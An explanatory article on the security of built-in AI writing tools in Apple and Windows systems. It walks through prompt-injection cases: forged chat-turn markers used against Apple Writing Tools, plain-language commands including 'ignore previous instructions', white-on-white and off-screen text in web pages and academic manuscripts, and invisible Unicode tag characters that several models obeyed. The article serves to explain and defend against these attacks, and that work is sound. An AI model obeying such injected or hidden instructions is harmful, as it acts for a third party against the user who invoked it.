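# Security of AI Writing Tools and Text-Rewriting Features in Consumer Operating Systems

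## What built-in writing tools do and what they can read

Writing tools are operating-system features that pass text to a language model, which proofreads, rewrites or summarises it, or drafts something new. Proofreading corrects spelling and grammar. Rewriting changes the wording but keeps the meaning, often in a tone the user picks from a menu, such as friendly or professional. Summarising condenses a long text into a paragraph or a few bullet points, and drafting starts from little more than the user's description. Chatbots could already do all of this before Apple, Microsoft and others put the commands into the keyboard, the right-click menu and the notification list, next to whatever text the user has open. That text is the tool's *source text*, whether the user or someone else wrote it.

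A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly, one small piece at a time. It has no separate machinery for proofreading or summarising, so to get a summary, the maker of the tool adds a written instruction to the source text and the model continues from there. The maker's standing instructions, which come before the source text, are the *system prompt*. The *prompt* is everything the model receives for one request, including both the instructions and the source text.

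Some models are small enough to run on the user's phone or computer. These *on-device models* can work without an internet connection. Cloud models are usually larger and run on a company's servers, so the source text has to leave the device. Apple and Microsoft use both kinds.

### Apple: from Writing Tools to Write with Siri

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features in its operating systems. The first of these features, including one called Writing Tools, arrived in late October 2024 with iOS 18.1, according to the news site 9to5Mac.

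In Apple's instructions for the Mac, the user selects text, opens the Writing Tools panel and picks a command. Proofread underlines each change and can show an explanation for it. Rewrite produces a new version, either in the same general tone or in one of three presets (Friendly, Professional, Concise). The user can also type a request in a field marked "Describe your change". Four other commands turn the selection into a summary, key points, a list or a table.

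In an editable document, Writing Tools puts the rewrite in the text itself, with buttons to compare it with the original or go back. In a PDF or other read-only document, the rewrite appears in a separate dialog, from which the user can copy it. A summary of a web page also comes without the Replace button. So Writing Tools routinely handles other people's text, and Apple's instructions suggest using it after reading something, such as a blog post, as well as after writing.

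In June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant that takes over these functions (Apple, 2026). Apple released the new operating systems on September 14. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* still labels Siri AI "beta". The assistant's writing feature is called Write with Siri.

iOS 27 beta 2 had a Siri button above the keyboard in most apps that use Apple's standard text components (Benjamin Mayo, *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri*, 9to5Mac). Tapping it opened a field where the user described the change in ordinary words. Siri edited the document first, then showed a panel with the text before and after the edit, undo buttons and an option to ask for more changes. Users could also make the request by voice, without tapping the button. *Write Emails Using Siri AI* (Intriago, 2026) describes similar steps in the Mail app, where the user can also ask Siri to send the finished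 email.

Write with Siri can also read much more than Writing Tools, which received the text the user selected. Siri AI can read what is on the screen and search the user's emails, messages, notes and files for material to put into a draft. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* gives sample requests such as "Summarize this" and "Write a quick response to this email", in which the user doesn't specify the text. In Mail and Messages, Siri can also imitate how the user normally writes to a given person. Apple's example is a manager the user tends to send short bullet points. To match that habit, Siri presumably has to use earlier messages to the manager, which the user did not select either.

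Writing Tools still exists, although the old panel was missing from the beta that 9to5Mac tried. An Apple engineer wrote in a developer-forum thread, Apple's *UIWritingToolsCoordinator isWritingToolsAvailable Functionality on iOS 27*, that on hardware that supports Writing Tools, apps should hide the button only when the device has Siri AI. The user guide likewise directs anyone who is not using Siri AI to Writing Tools.

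That group is large, partly because Apple (2026) withheld Siri AI, including its writing tools, from iPhones and iPads in the European Union and gave no release date, although Macs there can run it. Siri AI also launched in English, and Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* lists the five languages that Apple planned to add in October. Apple Intelligence also supports German, Italian, Turkish and several other languages not on that list, so people who use their phones in those languages have probably kept the older panel. Two Apple writing tools with quite different reach are therefore in use at the same time, and a test of one does not show how the other behaves.

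Other Apple features start without a request. In a second announcement in June, Apple (2026) described automatic proofreading, which offers spelling and grammar suggestions as the user types, and a feature that suggests file names based on a file's contents. An older feature summarizes incoming text. Once the user turns on Apple Intelligence, the Messages app shows a summary of the unread messages under each conversation until the user turns summaries off. Smart Reply, in the same app, suggests replies and puts the chosen one in the text field as a draft that the user can edit before sending.

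Apple also summarises notifications, and iPads have been able to prioritise them since iPadOS 18.4. In a test version of iOS 26, 9to5Mac found that summarised notifications were marked with italics, but only those from news apps also carried the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". A reader who does not know what the italics mean could mistake the summary of a text message for the message itself.

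### Windows: Notepad, Click to Do and the text box

Microsoft has put writing tools in several parts of Windows 11. The most established are in Notepad, the plain-text editor, which has Rewrite, Summarize and Write commands. Microsoft first grouped these under Copilot, the name of its AI assistant, but the menu is now called "Writing tools". The guide *Enable or Disable Writing Tools in Notepad app for Windows 11* traces the change to version 11.2512.28.0. By April 2026 the new name had reached ordinary users as well as Windows Insider testers, and the functions had not changed, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11 for everyone* (2026).

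Two of the three commands, Rewrite and Summarize, work on highlighted text. Microsoft says Rewrite can shorten or lengthen the text or change its tone or format, and that it returns three versions to choose from. Summarize offers a short, medium or long result, which the user can review before inserting it. Write creates new text from a description of what the user wants. It can also take a selection as reference, in which case it considers the "surrounding context" too, so someone who highlights one paragraph may give the model more than that paragraph. Write puts its result straight onto the page, and the user then keeps or discards it.

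Microsoft's *Notepad and Paint updates begin rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2026) announced that the company had extended streaming to all three commands, so the first words appear while the model is still producing the rest, whether it runs locally or in the cloud.

Click to Do works across apps on Copilot+ PCs (Microsoft's label for computers with a processor built for AI work) and on some cloud-hosted PCs. When the user holds the Windows key and clicks, the software analyses a screenshot to find text and images. It can therefore read words inside an image or an app that does not allow copying, but nothing in a minimised window. The user then highlights a passage and chooses an action. The choices include a summary, a bulleted list and three kinds of rewrite (casual, formal and "refine", which improves the grammar) if the passage has at least ten words, the user has signed in and the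 default language is English.

Microsoft's *Click to Do* describes how Windows sends a prompt containing the selected text and the chosen action to Phi Silica, a small language model that runs on the device, and streams back the answer. The same menu can also send the text to Word, a web search or the Copilot assistant. If the text is an email address, the menu can open a new email or Teams message to that address. Each of these hand-offs requires a click from the user, and most are unavailable in the European Economic Area. In China, the summary, the bulleted list and two of the three rewrites are also unavailable.

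A third feature, writing assistance, would rewrite and draft text in any text box in any app. Bowden, in *Windows 11 is gaining a powerful set of new AI productivity features*, reported that a preview was due in early 2026. It is unclear whether the feature has left preview. Accounts also differ on who gets it. Bowden relays Microsoft's statement that it will work on all Windows 11 machines, with offline use on Copilot+ PCs, while Windows Latest saw it in testing and called it exclusive to Copilot+ PCs "for now". Both can be right if Microsoft began with Copilot+ PCs. In the version Windows Latest shows, a small window beside the text field offers to proofread the text or rewrite it as concise, friendly or professional.

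Microsoft has also tried out features that can read more content. Windows Latest describes a File Explorer button that sends a whole file to Microsoft 365 Copilot for a summary, and Bowden lists AI summaries of the Outlook inbox. Microsoft has tested text editing by Copilot during a Copilot Vision session, in which the user shares the screen with the assistant.

Android phones and Google's Chrome browser have similar features. Samsung introduced tone suggestions in its keyboard and summaries in its Notes app with the Galaxy S24 in January 2024, and Google added a "Help me write" command to Chrome the following month.

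### What each feature reads and where its output goes

Three properties of a writing tool matter more for security than its name: how much text reaches the model, whether the user sees the output before it takes effect, and whether the software can do anything besides produce text.

| Feature | Text it reads | How the output appears | Can it act in other apps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Writing Tools | The selection, including read-only text | Replacement in the text, with a way back; a dialog for read-only text | No |
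| Apple Write with Siri | The selection or whole document, the screen, and personal messages, mail and files | Replacement in the text, then a before-and-after panel with undo | Yes, through Siri AI, which can for example send a message |
| Apple automatic proofreading | Text as the user types it | Suggestions | No |
| Apple Smart Reply | The message thread | A draft in the reply field | No; the user sends it |
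| Apple message and notification summaries | Unread messages and incoming notifications | A summary in the message list or the notification | No |
| Notepad Rewrite and Summarize | The selection | A preview that the user applies or inserts | No |
| Notepad Write | The user's request, any selection and the text around it | New text on the page, to keep or discard | No |
| Windows Click to Do | Text the user highlights anywhere on the screen | Text streamed back from the model | Only by hand-off, when the user clicks |
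| Windows writing assistance (preview) | The text box in use | Options in a small window beside the box | None reported |

A tool that shows a preview changes the document only after the user accepts the result, while one that replaces text directly leaves the user to check the change afterwards. Notification summaries appear without the user's approval, and a summary may be the only version of the message that the user reads that day.

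### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The model receives its instructions and the source text in the same prompt, and it may treat a sentence in the source text as an instruction. This can happen by accident. For example, if a user asks it to proofread "What is the capital of Peru?", the model may reply "Lima" instead of checking the spelling.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions other than those its operator or user intended. The operator is the company that built the tool and wrote its system prompt.

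In a *direct* prompt injection, the user supplies the injected text. Suppose a company builds a proofreading button whose system prompt tells the model only to correct errors. A user types a request into the document for a limerick instead of spelling corrections, then presses the button. If the model returns a limerick, the injection has worked. This doesn't deceive the user, who wrote the request, but the company may still object because the same approach might draw out material it meant to block.

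An *indirect* prompt injection comes from a third party, who places it in content that the user then gives to the model. For example, suppose the editor of a gardening newsletter adds a line asking any AI that summarises the issue to mention penguins. A subscriber selects the newsletter and asks for a summary, which lists penguins as one of the topics. The subscriber has no obvious way of telling that the newsletter was not about penguins. The editor needed no access to the subscriber's computer and did not have to know which writing tool the subscriber would use.

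### Who wrote the source text

Whether an indirect injection is possible depends mainly on where the source text came from, and there are three common situations.

The simplest input is the user's own draft, such as a cover letter the user wants to sound more formal. No outsider has had a chance to plant anything in it, so any instruction it contains could only be the user's own. The model can still make mistakes, and the text may still be sent to a server. Automatic proofreading mostly falls into this category because, although it runs without being asked, it checks words the user is typing at that moment.

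Users also deliberately run these tools on text that someone else wrote, such as a contract clause they paste into Notepad to shorten or a long web page they want summarized. They often have not read the text closely, and they ask for a summary so that they don't have to. Whoever wrote the text can therefore give the model input that the user may never read. The user still decides when to run the tool and on what text, and can avoid using it on a suspicious document.

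When a device automatically summarises incoming text, the user doesn't decide whether to give that text to the model. Apple's Messages app, for example, condenses unread conversations that the user has neither opened nor asked to have summarised. A sender needs only a phone number or address that reaches the device, and the model can process the message before the person sees it. Indirect injection is usually defined as involving a user who gives content to the model. That definition fits loosely here, because the user only switched the feature on, perhaps months earlier.

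Real requests mix these situations. An email reply may have the user's own writing above a stranger's quoted message, so a command that covers the whole document takes in both. Notepad's Write command can do the same to a lesser extent when it considers the text around a selection. Siri AI mixes them most. Even when a user asks it only to draft a quick response to an email, the source text is an email that somebody else wrote. If Siri then searches the user's mail for a date or a booking number to include, the prompt may also contain messages from people outside the exchange.

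## How selected text becomes part of the model's instructions

When a user selects text and picks a command such as Rewrite, the operating system inserts the selection into a *prompt template*, a fixed piece of text that contains the maker's system prompt and a gap for the source text. It then passes the completed prompt to the model.

### A rewrite request, step by step

Before the prompt reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Most tokens stand for ordinary text, but a few are *special tokens*, reserved to mark where one speaker's part of the prompt, called a *turn*, ends and another's begins. Chat models usually distinguish at least three speakers: the system (the maker of the tool), the user and the assistant (the model itself).

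Suppose someone has written the note "Bring the folding chairs on Saturday. Park behind the hall." and wants it to sound friendlier. With an invented template, the model would read these seven pieces in this order:

| Position | What the model reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that opens the system's turn | Template |
| 2 | Rewrite the text in a friendly tone. Keep its meaning. Return only the new version. | Template |
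| 3 | Marker that ends a turn | Template |
| 4 | Marker that opens the user's turn | Template |
| 5 | Bring the folding chairs on Saturday. Park behind the hall. | The user's selection |
| 6 | Marker that ends a turn | Template |
| 7 | Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Template |

The rows and the right-hand column are there for the reader. The model receives one sequence of numbers, with no label showing which came from the template and which from the selection.

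The model's input ends just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model was trained on many conversations in this format, in which a reply always followed that marker, so it produces a reply, one token at a time. The reply might be "Could you bring the folding chairs on Saturday? There's parking behind the hall." When the model produces the marker that ends a turn, the software stops generation, removes the marker and shows the text to the user.

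### Forged turns and Apple's 2024 templates

The source text can contain the characters that spell a marker. For example, the note about the chairs might continue with the end-of-turn marker, then the marker that opens a system turn, then a request to name a vegetable. If the tokenizer turns those characters into real special tokens, the user's turn ends early and a second system turn begins. This turn appears to come from the maker, but the note's writer forged it. The model may then output "carrot".

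To do this, an attacker needs to know what the markers look like. In the summer of 2024, a Reddit user, devanxd2000, found files containing Apple's markers in the first beta of macOS 15.1. They were in a system folder on Macs whose owners had also joined the Apple Intelligence beta. According to Tsai, in *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts*, there were 29 files, and several contained what looked like system prompts in plain English. One included the request "Do not hallucinate", which MacRumors quoted on August 6 in *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* (2024).

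The programmer Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, reproduced the same prompt with its structure intact. Apple instructs the model to use a set of questions and answers to expand a draft email reply, and to stay within 50 words. The instructions come between two placeholders, one for the system marker and one for the end-of-turn marker. Willison judged Apple's prompts "pretty susceptible" to injection. He had expected Apple to rely on adapters, which are small add-ons that train a model for a single task, and later added that Apple might be using both adapters and written prompts. If so, Apple does not rely on the written prompt alone to keep the model on task.

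The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence in MacOS 15.1 Beta 1 is vulnerable* describes how a developer, Evan Zhou, then tried to make Rewrite respond to text instead of rewriting it. Zhou first put a plain command to ignore the earlier instructions into the source text, but this failed. Zhou then used the files from Reddit, which showed how Apple separated the system's part from the user's, to write source text that ended the user's turn early and opened a system turn. The system turn told the model to disregard what came before and respond to the user. Zhou followed it with a user's turn containing only a greeting, and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. After some experimenting, Zhou got Rewrite to produce a response instead of a rewrite. This was a video demonstration, so it gives no attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants).

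9to5Mac's *Prompt injection attack on Apple Intelligence reveals a flaw* said the attack worked because anyone could read the markers in the files and Apple did not filter them out of the user's input. It said the flaw was easy to fix and that Apple would probably fix it before the public launch. Filtering the markers matters more than hiding them, since hiding a marker helps only until somebody finds or guesses it.

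On June 2, 2025, about seven months after the public launch, AppleInsider's *How to use an old injection trick* described a similar script that X user @Mia_Katsuragi had posted. AppleInsider pasted it into Notes on iOS with a question about who runs Apple, highlighted everything and chose the Friendly rewrite. Writing Tools produced an answer naming Tim Cook. heise's *Prompt hacking* reported that the script also worked in Notes on the Mac, where the answer replaced the highlighted text.

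When used as a chatbot, Writing Tools did not give very good answers. In *This prompt tricks Apple Intelligence into turning Writings Tools into a chatbot*, Hall found the answers weak on multi-step questions. One AppleInsider reader who tried the script got the wrong name for the head of a pharmacy chain.

So the expected fix either had not arrived or did not cover this script, which used a different spelling of the end-of-turn marker from the one in press accounts of Zhou's text. AppleInsider traced the script's spelling to a Reddit video from August 2024, in which Writing Tools wrote a short program. The same marker had therefore worked in both the beta and the released product, about ten months apart.

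It is unclear whether Apple has closed the gap since. In March 2026 it strengthened iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 against a different attack, which used a string that a computer search had tuned to make the model obey the text inside it. RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, the researchers' account of that attack, does not mention turn markers. The question still matters because macOS 27 includes Writing Tools, according to Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac*.

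### The same text from a stranger

All of these tests were direct injections, meaning that the person who ran the command had also put the script into the document. The tests produced a rather poor chatbot and put no one else's data at risk, so the press treated the trick as a curiosity.

The model would receive the same sequence if the script had come from someone else, because the invented template has one gap for the selection, whether the user typed the text or copied it from a stranger's email. But someone other than the user would benefit. A user who asks for a friendlier version of a supplier's message and gets text that the supplier dictated has lost control of the tool without knowing it.

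*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden text in it telling the model to approve the CV for interview. That text would be harmless if the candidate tested it at home on their own CV, but it is an attack when the recruiter runs the CV through a model.

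The Apple tests don't show how well such an attack would work in practice. The testers picked the command that worked best and selected the whole script, whereas an attacker would need the victim to do both. A long passage of markers and instructions would also look odd in an email, unless the sender hid it.

### What removing the markers achieves

Ordinary software can keep special tokens out of the source text. Before it fills the template, it can delete every string that spells a marker or *escape* the string, which means encoding it so that it no longer works as a marker. Escaping suits a writing tool better, since a programmer may well want to proofread a document about chat templates without losing the examples.

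The escaping rule has to cover the characters used in the markers, though. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested Handlebars, a widely used program for filling templates. By default, it escapes characters that are dangerous in web pages, including angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or hash signs. It therefore altered markers built from angle brackets but left role names followed by a colon unchanged, and a developer relying on the default would have had no warning of the difference. On GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, escaping cut the success rate of attacks using one angle-bracket format from 56% to 12%, but attacks using the colon format succeeded every time, with or without escaping.

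A more exact method uses the tokenizer, which can encode a marker in the source text either as one special token or as several ordinary tokens that spell the same characters. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this choice. They tested *agents*, models that can operate other software through tools, by putting a forged turn into the data a tool returned. An attack succeeded if the model then called a tool the attacker had named. The table gives attack success rates for injections meant to trigger a harmful action.

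| Model | Forged markers as special tokens | Same characters as ordinary text | Best alternative spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 81.2% |

On three of the four models, the change in encoding removed most of the attack's effect. Zhan and colleagues suggest that special tokens appear only at genuine boundaries in training, so the model learns to treat them as a sign that a new turn has begun. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which writes out some reasoning before it acts and could apparently work out from the characters alone that a turn was supposed to start. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the attack's success rate with ordinary text fell to 35.8%.

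In the last column, which comes from a separate set of test cases, the attacker knew about the defence and searched more than a hundred other spellings of the markers per model, none of which contained a special token. The best spelling for each model restored most of the attack's effect. On every model except Qwen3-8B, this spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token that the model represents internally in a similar way.

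Look-alike markers also work on commercial models. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, gave agents everyday tasks such as checking an email and adding a meeting to a calendar. They hid a second task of the same kind in the data and formatted it as a user message, using fake markers that the tokenizer treats as ordinary text. The agents carried out the hidden task more than 95% of the time on every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. Because the hidden tasks were no more suspicious than the real ones, the test measures whether a model treats text in the data as coming from the user, rather than whether it would carry out a harmful request.

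A model could avoid the mistake by looking back to the last special token and checking whose turn it opened. Edelman and colleagues argue that training puts little pressure on the model to learn this simple rule, because in normal conversations the style of a message and the words around it also show who is speaking. A model that relies on those cues does just as well unless someone fakes them.

Removing special tokens from source text is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and blocks the most direct attack. But the model may treat ordinary text that imitates a special token as if it were real. For the same reason, nobody outside Apple can tell whether the 2025 script reached the model as special tokens or as ordinary text that imitated them, and therefore whether a filter at the tokenizer would have stopped it.

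### Commands in plain language

If a sentence in the source text reads like a request, the model may carry it out, so an injection does not need markers.

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. In SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written site runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A database engine has separate procedures for executing commands and storing data, whereas a model uses every token in the same way, to predict the next one. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

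Escaping can't help here because text like "Park behind the hall" contains no reserved characters to escape. Software could delete known phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, but David C warns against relying on lists of such phrases because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. Developers can also train models to separate data from instructions, which makes the models less likely to obey injected text but does not guarantee that they will ignore it.

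In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for an explanation of prompt injection in the internal activity of four models. They built a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to estimate which speaker the model treats as the source of a piece of text. To keep the probe from learning style, they trained it on identical passages of web text marked as coming from different speakers. They then marked messages written by real users as tool output, which a model should treat only as information. The probe still estimated a 76% to 88% probability that the model treated these messages as a user's words.

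Attacks succeeded more often when models misread text in this way. Ye and colleagues placed a command to send out a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the wording around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in which the command registered least strongly as a user's words, and in 70% of those in which it registered most strongly. Stating in plain English that the text came from the user was an effective way to make it register more strongly. The models had 20 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), while AppleInsider put Apple's first on-device model at about 3 billion, so the exact figures may not apply to a phone.

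Writing tools may be more vulnerable than these agents in one respect. An agent's software labels a web page as tool output. Zhou had to end the *user's* turn to break out, which implies that Apple's template put the source text in that turn, where a chat model normally receives requests. A stranger's sentence there already has the user's authority, so an attacker doesn't need to forge it.

Zhou's plain command still failed, so a weakness in principle does not mean that every attempt works. Models vary widely in how well they resist such attempts. In Rashidi's tests, which included both plain commands and forged turns, attempts to make the model drop its task and print a chosen word succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini and never on Claude Haiku 4.5, with no escaping in either case. Ye and colleagues suspect that much of this resistance comes from recognising familiar attacks, and "ignore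 previous instructions" is one of the most familiar. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how Rewrite would have handled a less obvious phrase.

### Why rewriting is a hard case

A tool that rewrites an email has to process every sentence and carry its meaning into the new version, whereas an agent that only looks up a date in the email can disregard the rest. Many ordinary sentences are commands or requests, especially in recipes and work emails. In the note about the chairs, the tool must keep "Park behind the hall" as an instruction to the driver, and the model must not treat it as an instruction to itself.

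This rules out some defences that suit other software. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for agents, uses fixed rules to remove forged turns and their text from incoming data. It also replaces passages that address the agent about its task or its answer. Removing one sentence too many from a web page does an agent little harm. In a writing tool, the same error would delete part of the user's document, and someone proofreading an article about prompt injection could lose every example in it.

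Models can answer or obey the text they are asked to edit, even with no attacker involved. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of six models on 2,000 texts that contained a question or a request. The models were supposed to edit or translate each text and keep the question or request in it. GPT-4o, one of the six, also judged the results. On average, the models succeeded in 53% of translations, 46% of proofreading tasks, 40% of rewrites and 30% of tone changes, which Apple's Friendly and Professional presets also make. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to proofread a request for code that reformats dates, and it wrote the code instead.

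The models did worst on long passages that ended in a question about their content. They handled only 5% of these correctly, and usually failed by answering the question. GPT-4o's success rate at translating such passages fell from 31% on the shortest set to 2% on the longest.

A warning in the prompt helped only a little. Hwang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B, in translation tasks, to treat any question or instruction in the input as plain text. The model's success rate rose from 70% to 75% on reasoning questions and stayed at 82% on requests for code. Moving the real instruction to the end, after the source text, lowered the success rate on code requests to 8%.

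All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. The researchers also chose texts that were likely to cause confusion, so the figures do not measure how often a tool would fail on an ordinary letter. Most of the failures would be easy to notice, because the user would see a one-line answer in place of a page of text. An injection that changed only one sentence would be much harder to spot.

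## How instructions are hidden in text the user cannot see

A *hidden instruction* is an injected instruction that the model reads but the user does not see or notice. A web page or email consists of text plus directions for displaying it, such as the size, colour and position of each part. Instructions can be hidden because the user sees the page as a browser or mail app displays it, while the model usually receives the text without that display. If a recipe page contains a sentence in white letters on a white background, the user sees a blank strip, but the model may read the sentence like any other.

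Whether the sentence reaches the model depends on how the tool gets its text. Many tools take the user's selection, which should contain roughly what copying would. Users also copy text between programs, sometimes pasting it as plain text, which removes fonts, colours and links. Some assistants read the page source, the code from which the browser builds the page. Click to Do on Windows starts with a screenshot. The table shows what normally happens to hidden text with each method, though browsers and apps differ in the details.

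| Where the instruction is | Copying a selection | Pasting as plain text | Reading the page source | Reading a screen image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that is transparent or exactly matches the background | Kept | Kept, and now visible | Kept | Lost |
| Faint or small print | Kept | Kept, and now easy to read | Kept | Often kept |
| Text positioned outside the visible area | Kept if the selection runs across it | Kept, and now visible | Kept | Lost |
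| Text that the page tells the browser not to display | Usually lost | Already lost | Kept | Lost |
| Characters that render as nothing | Kept by most apps | Kept, and still invisible | Kept | Lost |
| Comments, metadata and alternative text | Usually lost | Already lost | Kept | Lost |
| The address behind a link | Kept with the formatting | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Visible text in a long document | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept if on screen |

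### Text styled to disappear

In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam page that advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve the page. The page's maker had shrunk some copies of the instruction to zero size, made others transparent or the same colour as the background, and placed others thousands of pixels outside the window. If one copy failed, another might work. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in real use.

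Other criminals have used the same styling. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found, one posing as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service. An attacker can also use styled text in an email to put a false warning into the email's summary.

Copying keeps most of this text because a selection follows the order of the document, whatever the colour or position of the words. Pasting it as plain text removes the styling that hid it, so the user can notice it. Browsers normally leave text that is set not to display out of the selection, so it reaches only tools that read the page's source. Even the source can be incomplete. The scam page also used a script to add instructions after the page had loaded, and a scanner that checked only the original code would have missed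 them.

Selecting text can reveal hidden instructions. The Decoder's *Researchers hide prompts in scientific papers to sway AI-powered peer review* reports that a white-on-white instruction in one academic paper became visible on a dark background or when the reader highlighted it. A user who drags the pointer across a page before pressing Summarize might therefore notice a highlighted strip where there seemed to be no text. They probably won't notice it if they select a 40-page document with one keystroke, and they won't get this clue at all with a tool that needs no selection.

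### Hidden text in academic manuscripts

That paper was one of 17 that Nikkei Asia reported on July 1, 2025. All were on arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They contained commands in white or tiny letters, meant for any language model a reviewer might use to write the review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, mostly in computer science, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

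In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for the known phrases and found 18 papers that contained them. Ten contained instructions for the model to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and minor, easily fixed weaknesses to mention. Lin found none on four other preprint sites, although the search would have missed commands in different words.

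The evidence on whether such commands work is mixed. Lin cites an experiment by Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, the hidden commands had no effect when the user asked for a negative review or critical comments. Both results make sense if the model follows the hidden command when the user's request doesn't specify a verdict, as with a request to summarise a paper.

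One author planned to withdraw the affected paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because the commands helped the authors. A real trap would use an instruction that revealed the use of AI without making the review more favourable, such as one to review a different paper.

The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, later set a trap closer to what Lin described. They announced that they would hide watermarks in material for reviewers, to flag anyone who pasted it into a chatbot and submitted the reply, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026).

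### Characters that render as nothing

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many characters with no visible shape. Some have ordinary uses, such as controlling how neighbouring letters join. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. After the researchers removed those with a visible effect, 130 remained. They warn that some of these may still show up in other programs. The removed characters included one that reverses the direction of the text, which attackers use to get commands past filters.

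One group, the *tag characters*, contains an invisible version of each basic letter, digit and punctuation mark. A sentence written in tags takes up no space on the screen, but many models can read it. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling, after the old character set that the tags copy. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested both tags and a second method, which spells each letter with eight invisible characters, using one for 0 and another for 1, so a 12-character command needs 96 of them.

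Pasting as plain text does not remove these characters, because they are text. Aiersilan and colleagues sent a hidden message through common programs, and it came through unchanged in Word, Google Docs, PDF files, Gmail, Outlook, Slack and several online course systems. It did not survive in posts on X or in certain versions of Apple Notes on iPhones and iPads. The blogging software WordPress also seems to remove tag characters, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024). Whether hidden instructions reach a writing tool may therefore depend on the app in which the user opens the text.

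#### FireTail's tests and the vendors' replies

In 2025 the security company FireTail tested several assistants with tag characters. Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. In one test, the visible part of the prompt was a request for five random words, but Gemini followed the invisible part and printed "FireTail" instead.

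In a second test, the invited user saw a calendar invitation titled "Meeting", but Gemini read the title out as "Meeting. It is optional." *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the researcher vict0ni's own account, reports that the hidden text could also replace the organiser's details and the meeting link, and that Gemini processed the event even if the user had not accepted it. Because the hidden words "It is optional" are not a command, a model that ignored every injected command could still have made this mistake.

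FireTail reported the problem to Google on September 18, 2025, and received a "no action" reply. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google regarded it as social engineering (deceiving a person rather than breaking software), not a security bug. The article describes the method as very small print, which is a different trick. Google's classification doesn't fit the calendar test well, since the user had nothing suspicious to inspect. Microsoft had treated a similar problem as a flaw. News reports in August 2024 said it had fixed one in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed data theft.

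FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (January 2026) described a variant, based on work by Paul Butler, that hides the text inside an emoji.

#### How often models obey invisible characters

Aiersilan and colleagues built a tool for teachers that adds an invisible instruction to an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the instruction tells the model to include a fixed code in its answer. The researchers ran 12 trials per model up to the end of July 2026 and combined the results with published reports. They rated Claude 3 to 4, GPT-4, several Gemini versions and Grok 4 Fast as following the instruction every time. The latest GPT-5 models never did, apparently because OpenAI removes the invisible characters first.

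The result for Claude contradicts FireTail's. The two groups may have tested different versions, or Anthropic may have removed the characters in one product but not in another. Claude's behaviour has since changed. Claude Opus 5 read the hidden instruction, did not follow it, and described it to the user.

In a separate test in August 2026, almost a year after FireTail's report to Google, Grok 4.5 and two Gemini models followed the hidden instructions in all 18 trials. The researchers then added a visible instruction to include no extra lines or codes. Gemini 3.1 Pro still added the hidden code in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five of six, but the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. So a system prompt that tells the model to return only the rewritten text may not prevent an invisible addition.

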